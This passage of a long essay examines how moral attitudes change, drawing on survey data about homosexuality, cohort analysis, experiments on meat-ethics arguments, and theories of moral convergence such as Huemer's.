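He concludes that the real motive for punishment is disgust. People confuse what revolts them physically with what is morally wrong, then look for any pretext to punish it. He accepts that their disgust is a real pain and should count for something. But if hating a practice were reason enough to punish it, a government could punish anything it chose to call heresy. A Protestant who wanted to burn sodomites could not consistently condemn the Portuguese for burning Jews. The law also let blackmailers ruin an innocent man with an accusation he could not disprove.

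Most of this reasoning would look familiar in a modern newspaper, but Bentham's attitudes would seem out of place. He calls the practice an abomination and a "miserable taste". Some of this language may have been caution, since his notes show he was anxious about expressing his views. Much of his evidence from Greece concerns relations between men and boys, which people now condemn far more strongly than he did. He also believed, on the authority of doctors, that masturbation was the most harmful sexual irregularity.

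Almost nobody read the essay, so it cannot have changed public opinion. England did not legalise sex between men until 1967, but the essay shows that an educated man in 1785 could argue for legalisation from premises his contemporaries would have recognised, even while sharing (or pretending to share) their disgust.

### What the surveys measured

The General Social Survey (GSS) has questioned large samples of American adults since 1972. In most waves since 1973 it has asked whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) reports that the share choosing "not wrong at all" was 11.8 percent in 1973, still only 13.6 percent in 1990, and 58.3 percent by 2018. The share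 answering "always wrong" rose from about 74 percent in 1973 to 78 percent in 1987, based on the raw counts on the GSS's *homosex* page.

Support for same-sex marriage rose even more, from 11.8 percent in 1988 to 67.5 percent in 2022, according to Rosenfeld (2023), in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*. He puts the rise at 1.67 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 0.34 for 504 attitudes in the GSS. Rosenfeld had to recalculate the trend because the word "should" was accidentally left out of the question between 2006 and 2018. Respondents in those years were asked whether same-sex couples "have the right to marry", which they could take as a question about the law. The correction slightly lowered his estimate of the rate of change, but same-sex marriage remained an extreme outlier.

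Small details of a survey can produce large apparent changes in attitudes. In Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Rights* tables, the share of Americans who thought gay sex should be legal seems to fall from 44 percent in November 1985 to 32 percent in July 1986. But in 1985 Gallup first asked whether homosexuals should have equal job opportunities, and in 1986 it did not. When Gallup asked the legality question both ways within a few weeks in May 2019, 83 percent said gay sex should be legal after the jobs question and 73 percent without it. The order of the questions could therefore account for most of the earlier fall, though some of it may have been a backlash during the AIDS epidemic.

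A later fall is harder to explain away because there was no similar change in question order. Support for legality dropped from 60 percent in early May 2003 to 48 percent in late July. Between the two polls, the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state laws against sodomy. Support took about four years to recover.

Answers to Gallup's June 1977 poll also suggest that many people had not thought the subject through. In that poll, 56 percent said homosexuals should have equal rights in job opportunities, while 65 percent said schools should not hire them as elementary teachers. At least a fifth of the sample gave both answers. Some of them probably believed that gay teachers were a danger to children, so their two answers would be consistent but based on a factual mistake. By 2019, 81 percent accepted gay elementary teachers.

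Downey's *Sexual morality* analyses GSS figures in which the share of Americans who thought premarital sex always or almost always wrong fell from about 47 percent in 1972 to 20 percent in 2024. Yet nearly everyone still condemns adultery, about as many as fifty years ago, and most people still condemn sex between young teenagers. Adultery hurts the betrayed spouse whatever other people believe about it, and Downey conjectures that objections based on immediate harm last longer than those based on religion or social norms.

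### The reversal

US acceptance of same-sex marriage and relations has fallen since about 2022. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts support for legal same-sex marriage at 27 percent in 1996, 71 percent in 2022 and 2023, and 65 percent in May 2026. The share who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022. It dropped to 64 percent in 2023, stayed there through the 2025 poll, and was 62 percent in 2026.

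Republicans account for most of the fall. Their support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent in 2026, while Democrats' support stayed at 87 percent and independents' fell six points. On the moral question, Republicans are roughly back to where they were between 2005 and 2014.

The GSS shows a similar turn. Ghenis reports that "not wrong" answers fell from 62 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2024. The pandemic forced the GSS to move from mostly face-to-face interviews to web and telephone, so its recent figures are less comparable than the older ones, but Gallup's separate series makes it unlikely that this change explains the whole fall. Support for legal abortion for any reason, however, rose from 56 to 60 percent over the same three years.

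The language model GPT-4o failed to predict the reversal. Ghenis told it to act as a social scientist in 2021, gave it the share of "not wrong" answers for six years between 1973 and 2021, and asked it for the 2024 share. It predicted 69 percent, about 14 points too high. Repeating the 2021 figure would have halved the error.

The models had done better on older data. Across 16 GSS questions, their average error in predicting 2024 from 2010 was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 points for assuming no change, and they predicted the direction of change correctly 94 percent of the time. But they were trained on text written after much of that change, so their predictions may partly have come from that text. The 2024 survey results were a fairer test because they came out after GPT-4o was trained.

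Ghenis hopes forecasts like these could show AI developers where human values are heading, and perhaps what people would value after reflection. But someone who treats the views in each later survey as wiser than those in the last would have to count both the rise in Americans' acceptance of homosexuality until 2022 and its partial decline since then as gains in wisdom.

He expects the long liberal trend to resume after an interruption in a polarised election year. Gallup's 2026 figures are lower than its 2024 ones, so the interruption has already outlasted the election. Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S* also predicted that support would start growing again if younger adults kept their views. But Ghenis found the GSS reversal concentrated among young adults as well as Republicans, which makes that assumption less safe.

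### Replacement and changes of mind

Cohort replacement alone can change a society's average opinion substantially. Suppose a population is split evenly between an older cohort, 20 percent of whom approve of something, and a younger cohort, 60 percent of whom approve. Overall approval is 40 percent. Years later, deaths and births have changed the shares to 30 and 70 percent. Overall approval is now 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 60, or 48 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. If approval had also risen by ten points within each cohort, the overall figure would be 58 percent. Cohort replacement would account for eight points of the rise, and changes within the cohorts for the other ten.

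Real surveys have many birth years instead of two groups, so Kranjac and Wagmiller used a regression. It estimates how much approval differs between people born one year apart, and how much it changes from one survey year to the next among people born in the same year. They multiplied the first number by the change in the population's average birth year to get the effect of replacement, and the second by the length of the period to get the change within cohorts. Over 1973 to 2018, change within cohorts accounted for about 58 percent of the rise in "not wrong at all" answers and replacement for 37 percent. (The two do not add up to exactly 100 because the method fits straight lines to a curved trend.)

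The totals hide a change of direction, which shows when the period is split in three:

| Period | Cohort replacement (points) | Change within cohorts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +4.8 | −4.6 |
| 1991–2002 | +4.9 | +9.6 |
| 2002–2018 | +8.2 | +21.0 |

Until 1991, more tolerant young people were joining the population while the existing generations became less tolerant, and the two changes almost cancelled out. After that, the existing generations became more tolerant too. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, points out that generational replacement is slow because it depends on older people dying, and that support for same-sex marriage rose much too fast for replacement alone to explain.

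The method cannot fully separate the effects of birth year, age and period. If people tend to become less tolerant as they get older, each column includes some of that effect. A rise within a cohort also doesn't necessarily mean that individuals changed their minds, because immigrants join cohorts and some kinds of people die earlier than others. Researchers have to question the same people again to measure individual change.

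Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used GSS panels that questioned the same adults three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two pictures of how people answer. In one, a person has a settled view, and her answers wobble around it because of her mood, the news or a misread question. In the other, she updates, and each new answer starts from the last one. If her view is settled, her first and second answers are equally good clues to her third. If she has really changed her mind, the second is a better clue. Their model is

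third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where α is a constant, β measures how predictable people are, and φ measures updating. A φ of 0.5 means settled views, and values closer to 1 mean that changes last.

For 75 of the 183 items, or about 40 percent, they found no sign of updating. Where they did find some, it was usually tiny. One of their examples is whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If those changes were all noise, about half, or 129, would give the new answer again at the third interview. The actual number was 147. So only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, showed evidence of a lasting change of mind.

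Attitudes to gay people were an exception. All six items on gay rights showed updating, and two of them, on gay marriage and on civil liberties for gay people, showed more of it than anything else in their categories. Support for legalising marijuana rose a lot in the same years, but few individuals seem to have changed their minds about it, and Kiley and Vaisey think most of that rise came from replacement. Their test can't detect a shift that moved everyone equally, because the constant α would absorb it, so they may have missed some real changes on other subjects.

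The change in attitudes to gay rights is a poor guide to how most moral opinions change. If Kiley and Vaisey are right, people usually form their views by early adulthood and keep them, so public opinion changes mainly as younger generations replace older ones. Adult reflection would then play little part, although young people may have thought about the question before settling on an answer.

The exception is still valuable because it comes closer than any vintage language model to the imagined visit of Benjamin Franklin. Between 1991 and 2018, approval within existing generations rose by about 30 points. Many people who had at first condemned homosexuality came to accept it after a few decades in a society that increasingly did. Their original disapproval was sincere and widely shared. The surveys do not record whether they thought about it or just got used to it.

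### Whether better arguments win

One group of researchers in Sweden thinks arguments explain much of the pattern. They start from surveys in which liberals mostly care whether an act harms someone or treats someone unfairly, while conservatives care about those things too but give similar weight to authority, loyalty and purity. *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2015) works out the consequences of this difference mathematically. An argument from fairness can persuade anyone, while an argument from purity can persuade only conservatives.

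In a hypothetical population of 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, each group is evenly split on some question. One side argues from fairness and the other from purity. In each round, everyone hears the opposing argument, and one in ten of those open to that kind of argument switches. In the first round, the fairness side gains five liberals and five conservatives, and the purity side gains five conservatives, so the split among conservatives stays the same. But the fairness side now has more supporters overall, so conservatives hear its arguments more often and drift toward it a little later than liberals.

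In 2019 Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues tested this on American opinion. They asked people online which kinds of moral argument support each side of an issue, and used the answers to score one side's advantage over the other in arguments about harm and fairness. They then compared the scores with 44 years of GSS data. The side with the advantage was more popular among liberals, as they had predicted. It also gained support over time among both liberals and conservatives, and did so faster when its advantage was larger.

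The study covered 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Supporters of same-sex marriage mostly appeal to fairness and opponents to authority and purity, so opinion should move quickly, and it did. On euthanasia and banning pornography, both sides have strong arguments about harm, and opinion has moved slowly. Nautilus quotes the researchers giving the same explanation for the slow movement on abortion and affirmative action. Strimling added that good arguments are not enough, because people also have to be discussing the question.

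*Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) found that different groups give very similar ratings, and that liberals and conservatives largely agree about which arguments belong to which side. This agreement matters because the scores would be useless if people simply credited their own side with the better arguments.

Jansson and Strimling (2025) later tested persuasion more directly in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, giving 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, whereas more conservative kinds of argument mostly persuaded conservatives. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling calls this a built-in tilt. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found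 that liberals who often discuss politics hold more liberal opinions than liberals who rarely do, while among conservatives discussion made little difference. That fits the theory fairly well, since conservatives should be persuaded by arguments from both sides, but talkative liberals may also differ from quiet ones in other ways.

A more serious problem is that the ratings are modern. People judged in the 2010s which side could appeal to harm and fairness, after decades of change in beliefs about homosexuality. Bentham spent most of his essay answering arguments about harm, such as the claims that sex between men ruined bodies, reduced populations and deprived women of husbands. American psychiatrists still classified homosexuality as a mental disorder when the GSS began. People rating the arguments in 1785, or even in 1960, might have given the advantage to opponents of homosexuality. So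 people may have had to learn that the supposed harms were not real, much as C. S. Lewis said of witchcraft, before the appeal to fairness could succeed.

Even if the theory is right, the winning side may not have won through reflection. A conservative who changes his mind because he sees that a law is unfair is responding to a reason he accepts, which is close to what reflection means. But the theory does not require him to decide, after careful thought, that purity matters less. Arguments from purity lose because fewer people respond to them, and a person who thinks purity matters could fairly describe the result as value drift. Support can even rise without a new argument. In Gallup's experiment with the order of its questions, asking first about equal job opportunities, which brings fairness to mind, raised support for legal gay sex by ten points.

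### Contact, television and religion

The other obvious explanation is that people found out they knew someone gay. The share of Americans who said they did rose from 61 percent in 1993 to 87 percent in 2013. Gay people are born into every kind of family, and their relatives usually love them before learning they are gay. Few other minorities are in that position, which may help explain why opinion about gay people changed unusually fast.

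In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) studied why people's views changed, using surveys of the same 1,378 Americans in 2008, 2014 and 2016. They compared each person only with their own earlier answers, so fixed traits such as upbringing could not produce a false link. When someone went from having no gay friends or relatives to having some, their probability of supporting full marriage rights rose by more than 20 percentage points. People who went to church less often, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians or gained more education also became more supportive, but contact with gay friends or relatives had the largest overall effect.

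Support could instead lead to contact, because gay people are more likely to come out to friends who already seem sympathetic. Lee and Mutz fitted a second model that allowed for this and still found an effect of contact. But together, the causes they measured explain only about 4 of the 13 points by which support rose in their sample.

Television may account for some of the rest. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention the comedian Ellen DeGeneres, who came out in 1997, and the gay characters in popular series such as *Friends*. They also describe how campaigners and journalists came to present the issue as one of civil rights instead of religion, and how Massachusetts and then other states legalised same-sex marriage. The timing fits all of these explanations, so their decomposition cannot separate the effects.

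Falling religiosity probably contributed less to the change than people tend to assume. Downey (2023) found that the decline in religious affiliation contributed only modestly to the decline in disapproval. In Lee and Mutz's panel, attending church less made people more supportive, but giving up religion altogether did not.

These explanations and the one about arguments can all be true. A mother who learns that her son is gay may find it much harder to believe that people like him are dangerous, and much easier to see what the law does to him, even though she has heard no new moral principle. Like Thomas Haskell's sugar buyers and Lynn Hunt's novel readers, she changes her mind partly because she has new information.

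None of these explanations accounts well for the recent reversal. Republicans still had gay relatives after 2022, and the argument from fairness was as good as before. Gallup notes that approval fell as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes, which suggests that many people take their opinions from their party. They may also have done so when approval was rising. Kiley and Vaisey think so, because prominent Democrats, including Barack Obama, and some Republicans endorsed gay marriage during the years they studied. Lee and Mutz looked for signs that Democrats or black Americans had followed Obama in particular and found none. Still, people who began to approve because their party's leaders did would have had little reason of their own to continue when those leaders stopped.

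## Animals and experiments on moral argument

Most heterosexual Americans gave up very little when they came to accept gay people, but giving up meat would change what most people eat every day. The treatment of animals is therefore a harder test of moral argument. The case against eating animals is old, widely known and fairly simple, and most people who have heard it still eat meat. Researchers have also tested this argument in controlled experiments, which nobody could do for arguments about slavery or heresy.

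### From Porphyry to Singer

The third-century philosopher Porphyry wrote *On Abstinence from Killing Animals* to a friend who had gone back to eating meat. Porphyry's opponents, mainly Stoics, held that people owe justice only to rational beings. He replied that animals have some share of reason because they perceive, remember, learn and communicate. He argued that we can eat plants without injustice because they feel nothing, but that killing a harmless animal for pleasure wrongs it. He reported the objection that human life would become impossible if people owed justice to animals. He said his advice was for philosophers, not for soldiers, athletes or manual workers.

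Jeremy Bentham left his essay on sodomy unpublished, but he published his view of animals in a footnote to a 1789 book. He wrote that the French had already discovered that black skin was no reason to abandon a person to a tormentor, and he hoped people would one day see that the number of a creature's legs was no reason either. He argued that the test should be "Can they suffer?" rather than whether they can reason, because a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby.

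In the same footnote, Bentham defended eating meat. He thought people were better off for it and animals were no worse off, since animals do not dread the future and a butcher can kill them more quickly than they would die in nature. His argument does not justify keeping an animal in a crate for months before it is killed.

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer took the argument further in *Animal Liberation* (1975). His case against factory farming rests on five claims:

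- Suffering is bad whoever suffers it, and equal suffering deserves equal weight whatever the species.
- Farm animals can suffer, and factory farms make them suffer a great deal.
- Most people in rich countries can eat well without meat, so they gain mainly the pleasure of its taste.
- That pleasure matters much less than the suffering.
- If people buy less meat, farmers will raise fewer animals this way.

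He concludes that most people in rich countries should stop buying factory-farmed meat.

The first claim is the most controversial, but the argument needs only a weak version of it. Someone who thinks a pig's pain counts for a tenth as much as a person's still has to explain why the taste of bacon justifies keeping the pig in a crate. Critics of the last claim say that one shopper doesn't change what a supermarket orders. The usual reply is that if the supermarket orders a thousand fewer chickens whenever a thousand customers stop buying them, each customer has about one chance in a thousand of triggering that reduction, so each reduces the order by one chicken on average.

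### Entertainment and food

People have largely stopped hurting animals for fun. The burning cat in Yudkowsky's list of old entertainments comes from a real custom in Paris, where people burned live cats on a midsummer bonfire. The young Louis XIV lit it in 1648. Crowds in England paid to watch dogs attack chained bears. Parliament banned bear-baiting, bull-baiting and cockfighting in 1835, and many other countries have passed similar laws. Most people today would find the cat-burning sickening, though bullfighting survives in Spain and a few other places.

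Arguments about suffering probably contributed to the 1835 ban on bear-baiting, but other motives did too. The historian Macaulay joked that the Puritans hated bear-baiting for the pleasure it gave the spectators rather than the pain it gave the bear. When the House of Commons debated a ban on bull-baiting in 1800, William Windham objected that it would take away the sport of the poor while the rich went on hunting. The 1835 act left fox-hunting alone, and hunting foxes with dogs remained legal in England until 2005. So the members of Parliament who banned bear-baiting gave up very little, like the people of Nottingham who signed petitions against slavery.

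Meanwhile, the number of animals killed for food has grown enormously. *Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021) puts it at about 70 billion land animals a year, 74 percent of them from factory farms. More recent United Nations counts, which exclude fish, are above 80 billion, most of them chickens. The world produces about five times as much meat as in 1961, and roughly twice as much per person.

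Haile and colleagues describe standard practice in the United States, where factory farms hold about 99 percent of farmed animals. Farmers confine pigs for months in 14-square-foot crates too small for them to turn around in. A caged hen has less floor space than a sheet of office paper, and workers cut off a third to a half of her beak to limit the injuries she causes other hens. Up to 30 percent of hens have broken bones before slaughter.

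All this expanded after Bentham wrote his footnote, and much of it after Singer published his book. Farm Transparency Project's *Meat consumption is rising. Could this animal cruelty video slow it down?* notes that many Americans tell pollsters they are trying to cut back on meat, while the country eats more of it. In Gallup polls, 6 percent of Americans said they were vegetarian in 1999, and 4 percent said so in 2023.

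Argument may still have had some effect, since meat became cheaper and billions of people became richer, and consumption might have grown even more if nobody had objected. Rising consumption doesn't mean that people care less about animals than they used to. But the two histories fit a pattern in which arguments about animals succeed when people can act on them with little sacrifice.

The European Union has banned the barest cages for hens since 2012, and in 2018 about 63 percent of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from closely confined animals. Many of those voters had presumably been buying the cheapest eggs. One shopper who pays more for eggs barely changes anything, whereas a law changes the whole industry and raises the price for everyone. British taxpayers and sugar buyers shared the cost of abolishing slavery in much the same way. So what people buy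 may be a poor guide to what they would support if everyone else had to go along with it.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested whether teaching this argument changes what people eat. Singer and Cokelet expected it to. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, because he had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but reported eating it about as often.

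The experiment began with 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week in 2017, about half the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify causing so much suffering. They discussed it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant and could watch an eleven-minute film with footage from factory farms. The charity groups did the same with an article by Singer on world poverty.

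The researchers then obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students, who did not know that their purchases were being studied. They concentrated on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks. The share containing meat fell from 52 percent before the class to 45 percent afterwards in the meat groups, and stayed at 52 percent in the charity groups. The effect lasted at least several weeks. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43 percent of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent in the charity groups.

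Most of the fall in meat purchases came from many students buying somewhat less. Among the students who bought the least meat, only one seemed to have become a vegetarian.

Two other results were less encouraging. The researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with good vegan options, and 90 percent of those who used them bought meat or fish, whichever class they had taken. Only a third of the vouchers were used, so this test could easily have missed a small effect. Singer's article on poverty also seems not to have persuaded students to live more simply, since those who had read it were slightly less inclined to plan on avoiding luxuries than those who had read about meat.

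The team repeated the study in 2019 with 730 students in three courses. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) report in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* that the share of all purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 23 percent among students taking the courses, but barely changed among those who were not. The share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent. This time the purchase data covered only 113 of the students, and the comparison group was other students at the university rather than a randomly chosen half of the same classes.

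The second study tested which part of the teaching mattered. All the teaching assistants who taught about meat in 2017 were vegetarians, so students may have been copying them. In 2019 most were not vegetarians, and their students cut back by about as much. The study also tested the effect of the film by showing it to only half the groups. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions or to how many anonymously pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. It may have affected what they bought, since meat fell from 30 to 21 percent of purchases with the film and from 30 to 25 percent without it, but the numbers were too small to be sure.

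Reading and discussion therefore seem to have changed opinions, and probably some purchases, but this doesn't quite show that the argument itself caused the changes. The share of students who took the pledge ranged from 5 to 79 percent across discussion groups, and in one group several students seemed to follow a classmate who stood up and announced that they would take it. Opinions also predicted purchases only weakly. Among students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, 20 percent of later purchases contained meat, compared with 26 percent among the others. Rachels may have persuaded some students, while others may have felt disgusted or discovered that avoiding meat was less eccentric than they had thought.

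### Lectures, leaflets and films

The experiment with the longest follow-up used a lecture that did not give animal suffering as a reason to eat less meat. In *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023) randomly assigned economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles to a talk about meat or a control condition. The talk lasted about 50 minutes, roughly 25 on climate change and 20 on health. It ended by encouraging students to eat less meat, and they received a list of plant-based meals in the dining halls.

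The researchers tracked 213 students through more than 100,000 meals. Over three years, the talk reduced the probability that a meal contained meat by 5.6 percentage points. The yearly effect grew from 4.6 to 9.7 points, but this was mostly because older students, who had responded less, graduated and left the sample. Among the 145 students who stayed throughout, the effect was fairly steady, between 7.5 and 9.7 points. The three-year record shows no sign of the fading suggested by an earlier report that covered only the first year.

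A three-year effect from one talk is remarkable, and the result needs repeating because the researchers had only about ten classes to assign. The talk also gave students a selfish reason to change, so some may have changed their diets to avoid heart disease rather than because a moral argument persuaded them.

Less intensive attempts to persuade people have mostly failed. Haile and colleagues gave 685 students a leaflet about either factory farms or puppy breeding, then followed about 200,000 of their meals. The farm leaflet had no significant effect overall, and the data rule out a lasting reduction of more than about two percentage points. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three trials of a 20-minute film. The film changed viewers' intentions a lot but not their eating, so studies that measure only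 intentions probably greatly overstate how well persuasion works.

*Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants. It included only studies that measured consumption at least a day after the attempt to change it began. The average reduction was 0.07 standard deviations. If people's weekly number of meat meals had a standard deviation of five, this would mean about one meat meal fewer every three weeks. After correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average was indistinguishable from zero. Appeals to animal welfare had a smaller average effect (0.03) than appeals to health (0.08) or the environment (0.09).

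Campaigns against only red and processed meat did better, at 0.25, but nobody knows how much chicken people ate instead. Because a chicken is much smaller than a cow, someone who switches from beef to chicken for the climate may cause many more animals to suffer.

Two newer trials are consistent with these findings. Lisa Kramer and Peter Landry of the University of Toronto showed some of their 1,149 students a 16-minute clip about pigs from the documentary *Dominion*. Faunalytics' *Can Informative Videos Reduce Meat Consumption?* reports that the clip reduced students' self-reported demand for pork and other meat a week later. Viewers reported a lot of sadness and disgust, but only shame was associated with choosing a meatless meal. In France, *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge* (2025) asked students to pledge to eat less meat for a month. They did so and were still eating less three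 months afterwards, but by then the control group had cut back just as much.

The classroom studies are the best evidence that moral argument can change what people do, but they come from one team at one university. The wider literature suggests that most shorter appeals have very little effect. Perhaps an hour of discussion with classmates is more effective than a leaflet.

### One lesson and several centuries

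A randomised trial can isolate the effect of an argument, which is usually impossible with historical evidence. Opinion about gay people changed while television, religion, the law and political parties were also changing, so we can't be sure how much of the change came from arguments. In Riverside, students in both kinds of discussion group saw the same menus and the same news, so the different topics most likely explain the difference in what they bought. Assignment to the groups in 2017 was not fully random, but the groups had bought almost exactly the same amount of meat before the discussions.

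Trials are a poor guide to what centuries of argument could do, because an experimenter holds prices, laws, menus and friends' habits constant, while a successful moral movement changes all of them. If an argument persuades a few people to open vegetarian restaurants, the next person to hear it will find it easier to act on. Children who grow up without meat may not need persuading. Most participants in these trials were also students who heard one side's case once or twice, whereas John Newton took forty years to publish his attack on the slave trade.

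Small effects might therefore add up over generations, or they might stop accumulating early, because people probably first give up the meat meals they care about least. No existing trial has run long enough to show which happens.

### Whether people have rejected the argument

If people would still accept factory farming after carefully considering the argument against it, a future without meat would embody values that many of us reject on reflection. If they have not thought it through, such a future might be closer to our own reflected values than the present is.

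There is some support for the first reading. Even after the class, almost half of the students in the second Riverside study did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. A person can understand Singer and still think that animals matter very little compared with people, or that morality is an agreement among beings who can make one. Many people also think there is nothing wrong in principle with killing animals, because farmers have always done it.

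But many people's acceptance of factory farming seems to depend on not looking at it closely. Haile and colleagues cite a survey in which 58 percent of Americans agreed that most farmed animals are treated well, which is hard to reconcile with the use of crates and cages. In the same survey, 49 percent supported a ban on factory farming and 47 percent a ban on slaughterhouses, though nearly all of them presumably ate meat. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and some may not have considered how a ban on slaughterhouses would affect what they eat. Even so, people with a settled view in favour of the system would not give these answers.

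Haile and colleagues also describe research in which people who learned how animals suffer in meat production responded by rating the animals' minds as less developed. The animals had not changed, so this looks like an excuse, much like those slaveholders made when critics attacked them.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that philosophers who write on the subject widely agree, though not unanimously, that a typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat. But philosophers who already care about animals are more likely to write about them. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if many of them had started out trying to defend eating meat.

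Another possibility is that people accept the argument but don't act on it, like the philosophy professors who condemn eating meat and still eat it. Bernard Williams gives a similar account of the Greeks, who saw that slavery was terrible for the slave but kept practising it. A person who buys meat every day may therefore have already reflected and concluded that it is wrong. Cheap meat grown from cells would be a good test. If people who switched to it soon came to see factory farms as they now see cat-burning, then cost and habit had probably held them back more than disagreement.

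The second and third readings fit the evidence on factory farming better than the first, but they are less convincing about killing animals as such. Bentham thought as hard about animal suffering as anyone of his time and saw nothing wrong with killing animals quickly, and many thoughtful people still agree with him.

A future that had given up factory farms would not be alien in most senses. Porphyry would have understood it, and so would most people who eat meat today, even if they resented it. But Singer's first premise also applies to suffering that no human causes. Vast numbers of wild animals starve, freeze or are eaten alive, and some philosophers have argued that people should eventually intervene if they can do so safely. If our descendants redesigned predators, or managed every forest for the welfare of its mice, they would be acting on a principle that Bentham published in 1789,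 yet most people alive today, including many vegetarians, would probably be appalled.

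## Whether societies converge

If only people raised on European philosophy would ever conclude that predators should be redesigned, that conclusion may owe more to their upbringing than to good reasons. It would look much less arbitrary if people in several unconnected societies reached it by thinking. One society's history can't settle which is the case, because it happened only once.

Agreement between societies is good evidence only if they reached it independently. But societies constantly copy, conquer and trade with each other. Abolition, for example, spread mostly from one society to another.

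Infanticide comes closer to a fair test of convergence. Greeks and Romans often left unwanted babies outdoors to die. Christianity and Islam later condemned this, but they are hardly independent cases, since Islam inherited a good deal from Christianity. Attitudes changed in a similar way in eastern Japan. The historian Fabian Drixler estimates that perhaps a third of lives there ended in infanticide in the eighteenth century, when many villagers thought that parents could, and sometimes should, kill some of their newborns. By 1850 most women in the region had to report their pregnancies to the authorities, and most of the poor could apply for money to raise their children. Japan had shut out Christianity and most Western influence, so its reformers can hardly have copied Europe's. But officials had practical motives as well as moral ones, since they worried about shrinking villages and falling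 tax revenue.

### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

Some philosophers think societies converge because they are discovering moral truths. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that the world has been moving towards liberalism for centuries. By liberalism he means treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. This definition is broad enough to include most modern conservatives.

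Huemer cites estimates that 10 to 30 percent of people in "primitive" societies were killed by other people. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country had a genuine democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half did when he was writing. Every country has outlawed slavery. He also argues that Britain lost its empire because the British had a conscience, but he understates how poor and exhausted Britain was in 1947.

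He considers several explanations that do not involve moral truth. Genetic evolution is far too slow to explain changes like the decline of racism in the United States in the 1960s. Saying that the culture changed does not explain why it changed in this direction. He thinks random cultural change is unlikely because attitudes to slavery, war, torture and votes for women all moved in ways that fit one coherent outlook, and kept moving the same way for centuries in nearly every society.

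Huemer thinks the history of science looks similar. Some ancient Egyptians believed that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and the Iroquois believed that a muskrat had made the continents by piling mud on a turtle. Astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree about how the Earth formed, because there was a fact to find and people had some ability to find it.

Huemer holds that people can recognise some moral truths by reason, much as they recognise mathematical ones, but that emotion and upbringing distort their judgement. In each generation, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest. They tend to argue better and to be writers or professors, so they shift opinion a little, and later reformers start from there. Huemer's example is John Locke, who argued for religious toleration but did not extend it to atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, it was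 easier to persuade them to extend toleration further. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate in this way, and slavery is unjust, then people were likely to abolish it eventually.

This theory fits some of the history better than the rest. Gregory of Nyssa condemned slavery when his neighbours accepted it, but slavery continued long after his death. The ministers and professors who defended American slavery as a positive good were also educated and influential, so reformers do not always have the advantage Huemer attributes to them. His best point is that liberal values oppose the biases we would expect people to have. It is easy to see why genetic and cultural evolution would both lead people to value their own group above strangers, and less obvious why either would lead them to believe that everyone is equal.

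### Explanations without moral discovery

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives three other explanations of the liberal trend.

The trend may be a single shift that could easily have gone another way. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Alternatively, industrial economies may favour liberal values, perhaps because societies that hold them grow richer. In that case, the trend might end once the economy no longer needs human workers. Finally, countries may conform because unusual values make trade harder and war more likely.

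Pressure to conform can change what people sincerely believe. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church in the nineteenth century, and the United States government pressed the Church hard to give it up. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and a survey of only their present views would not reveal that pressure.

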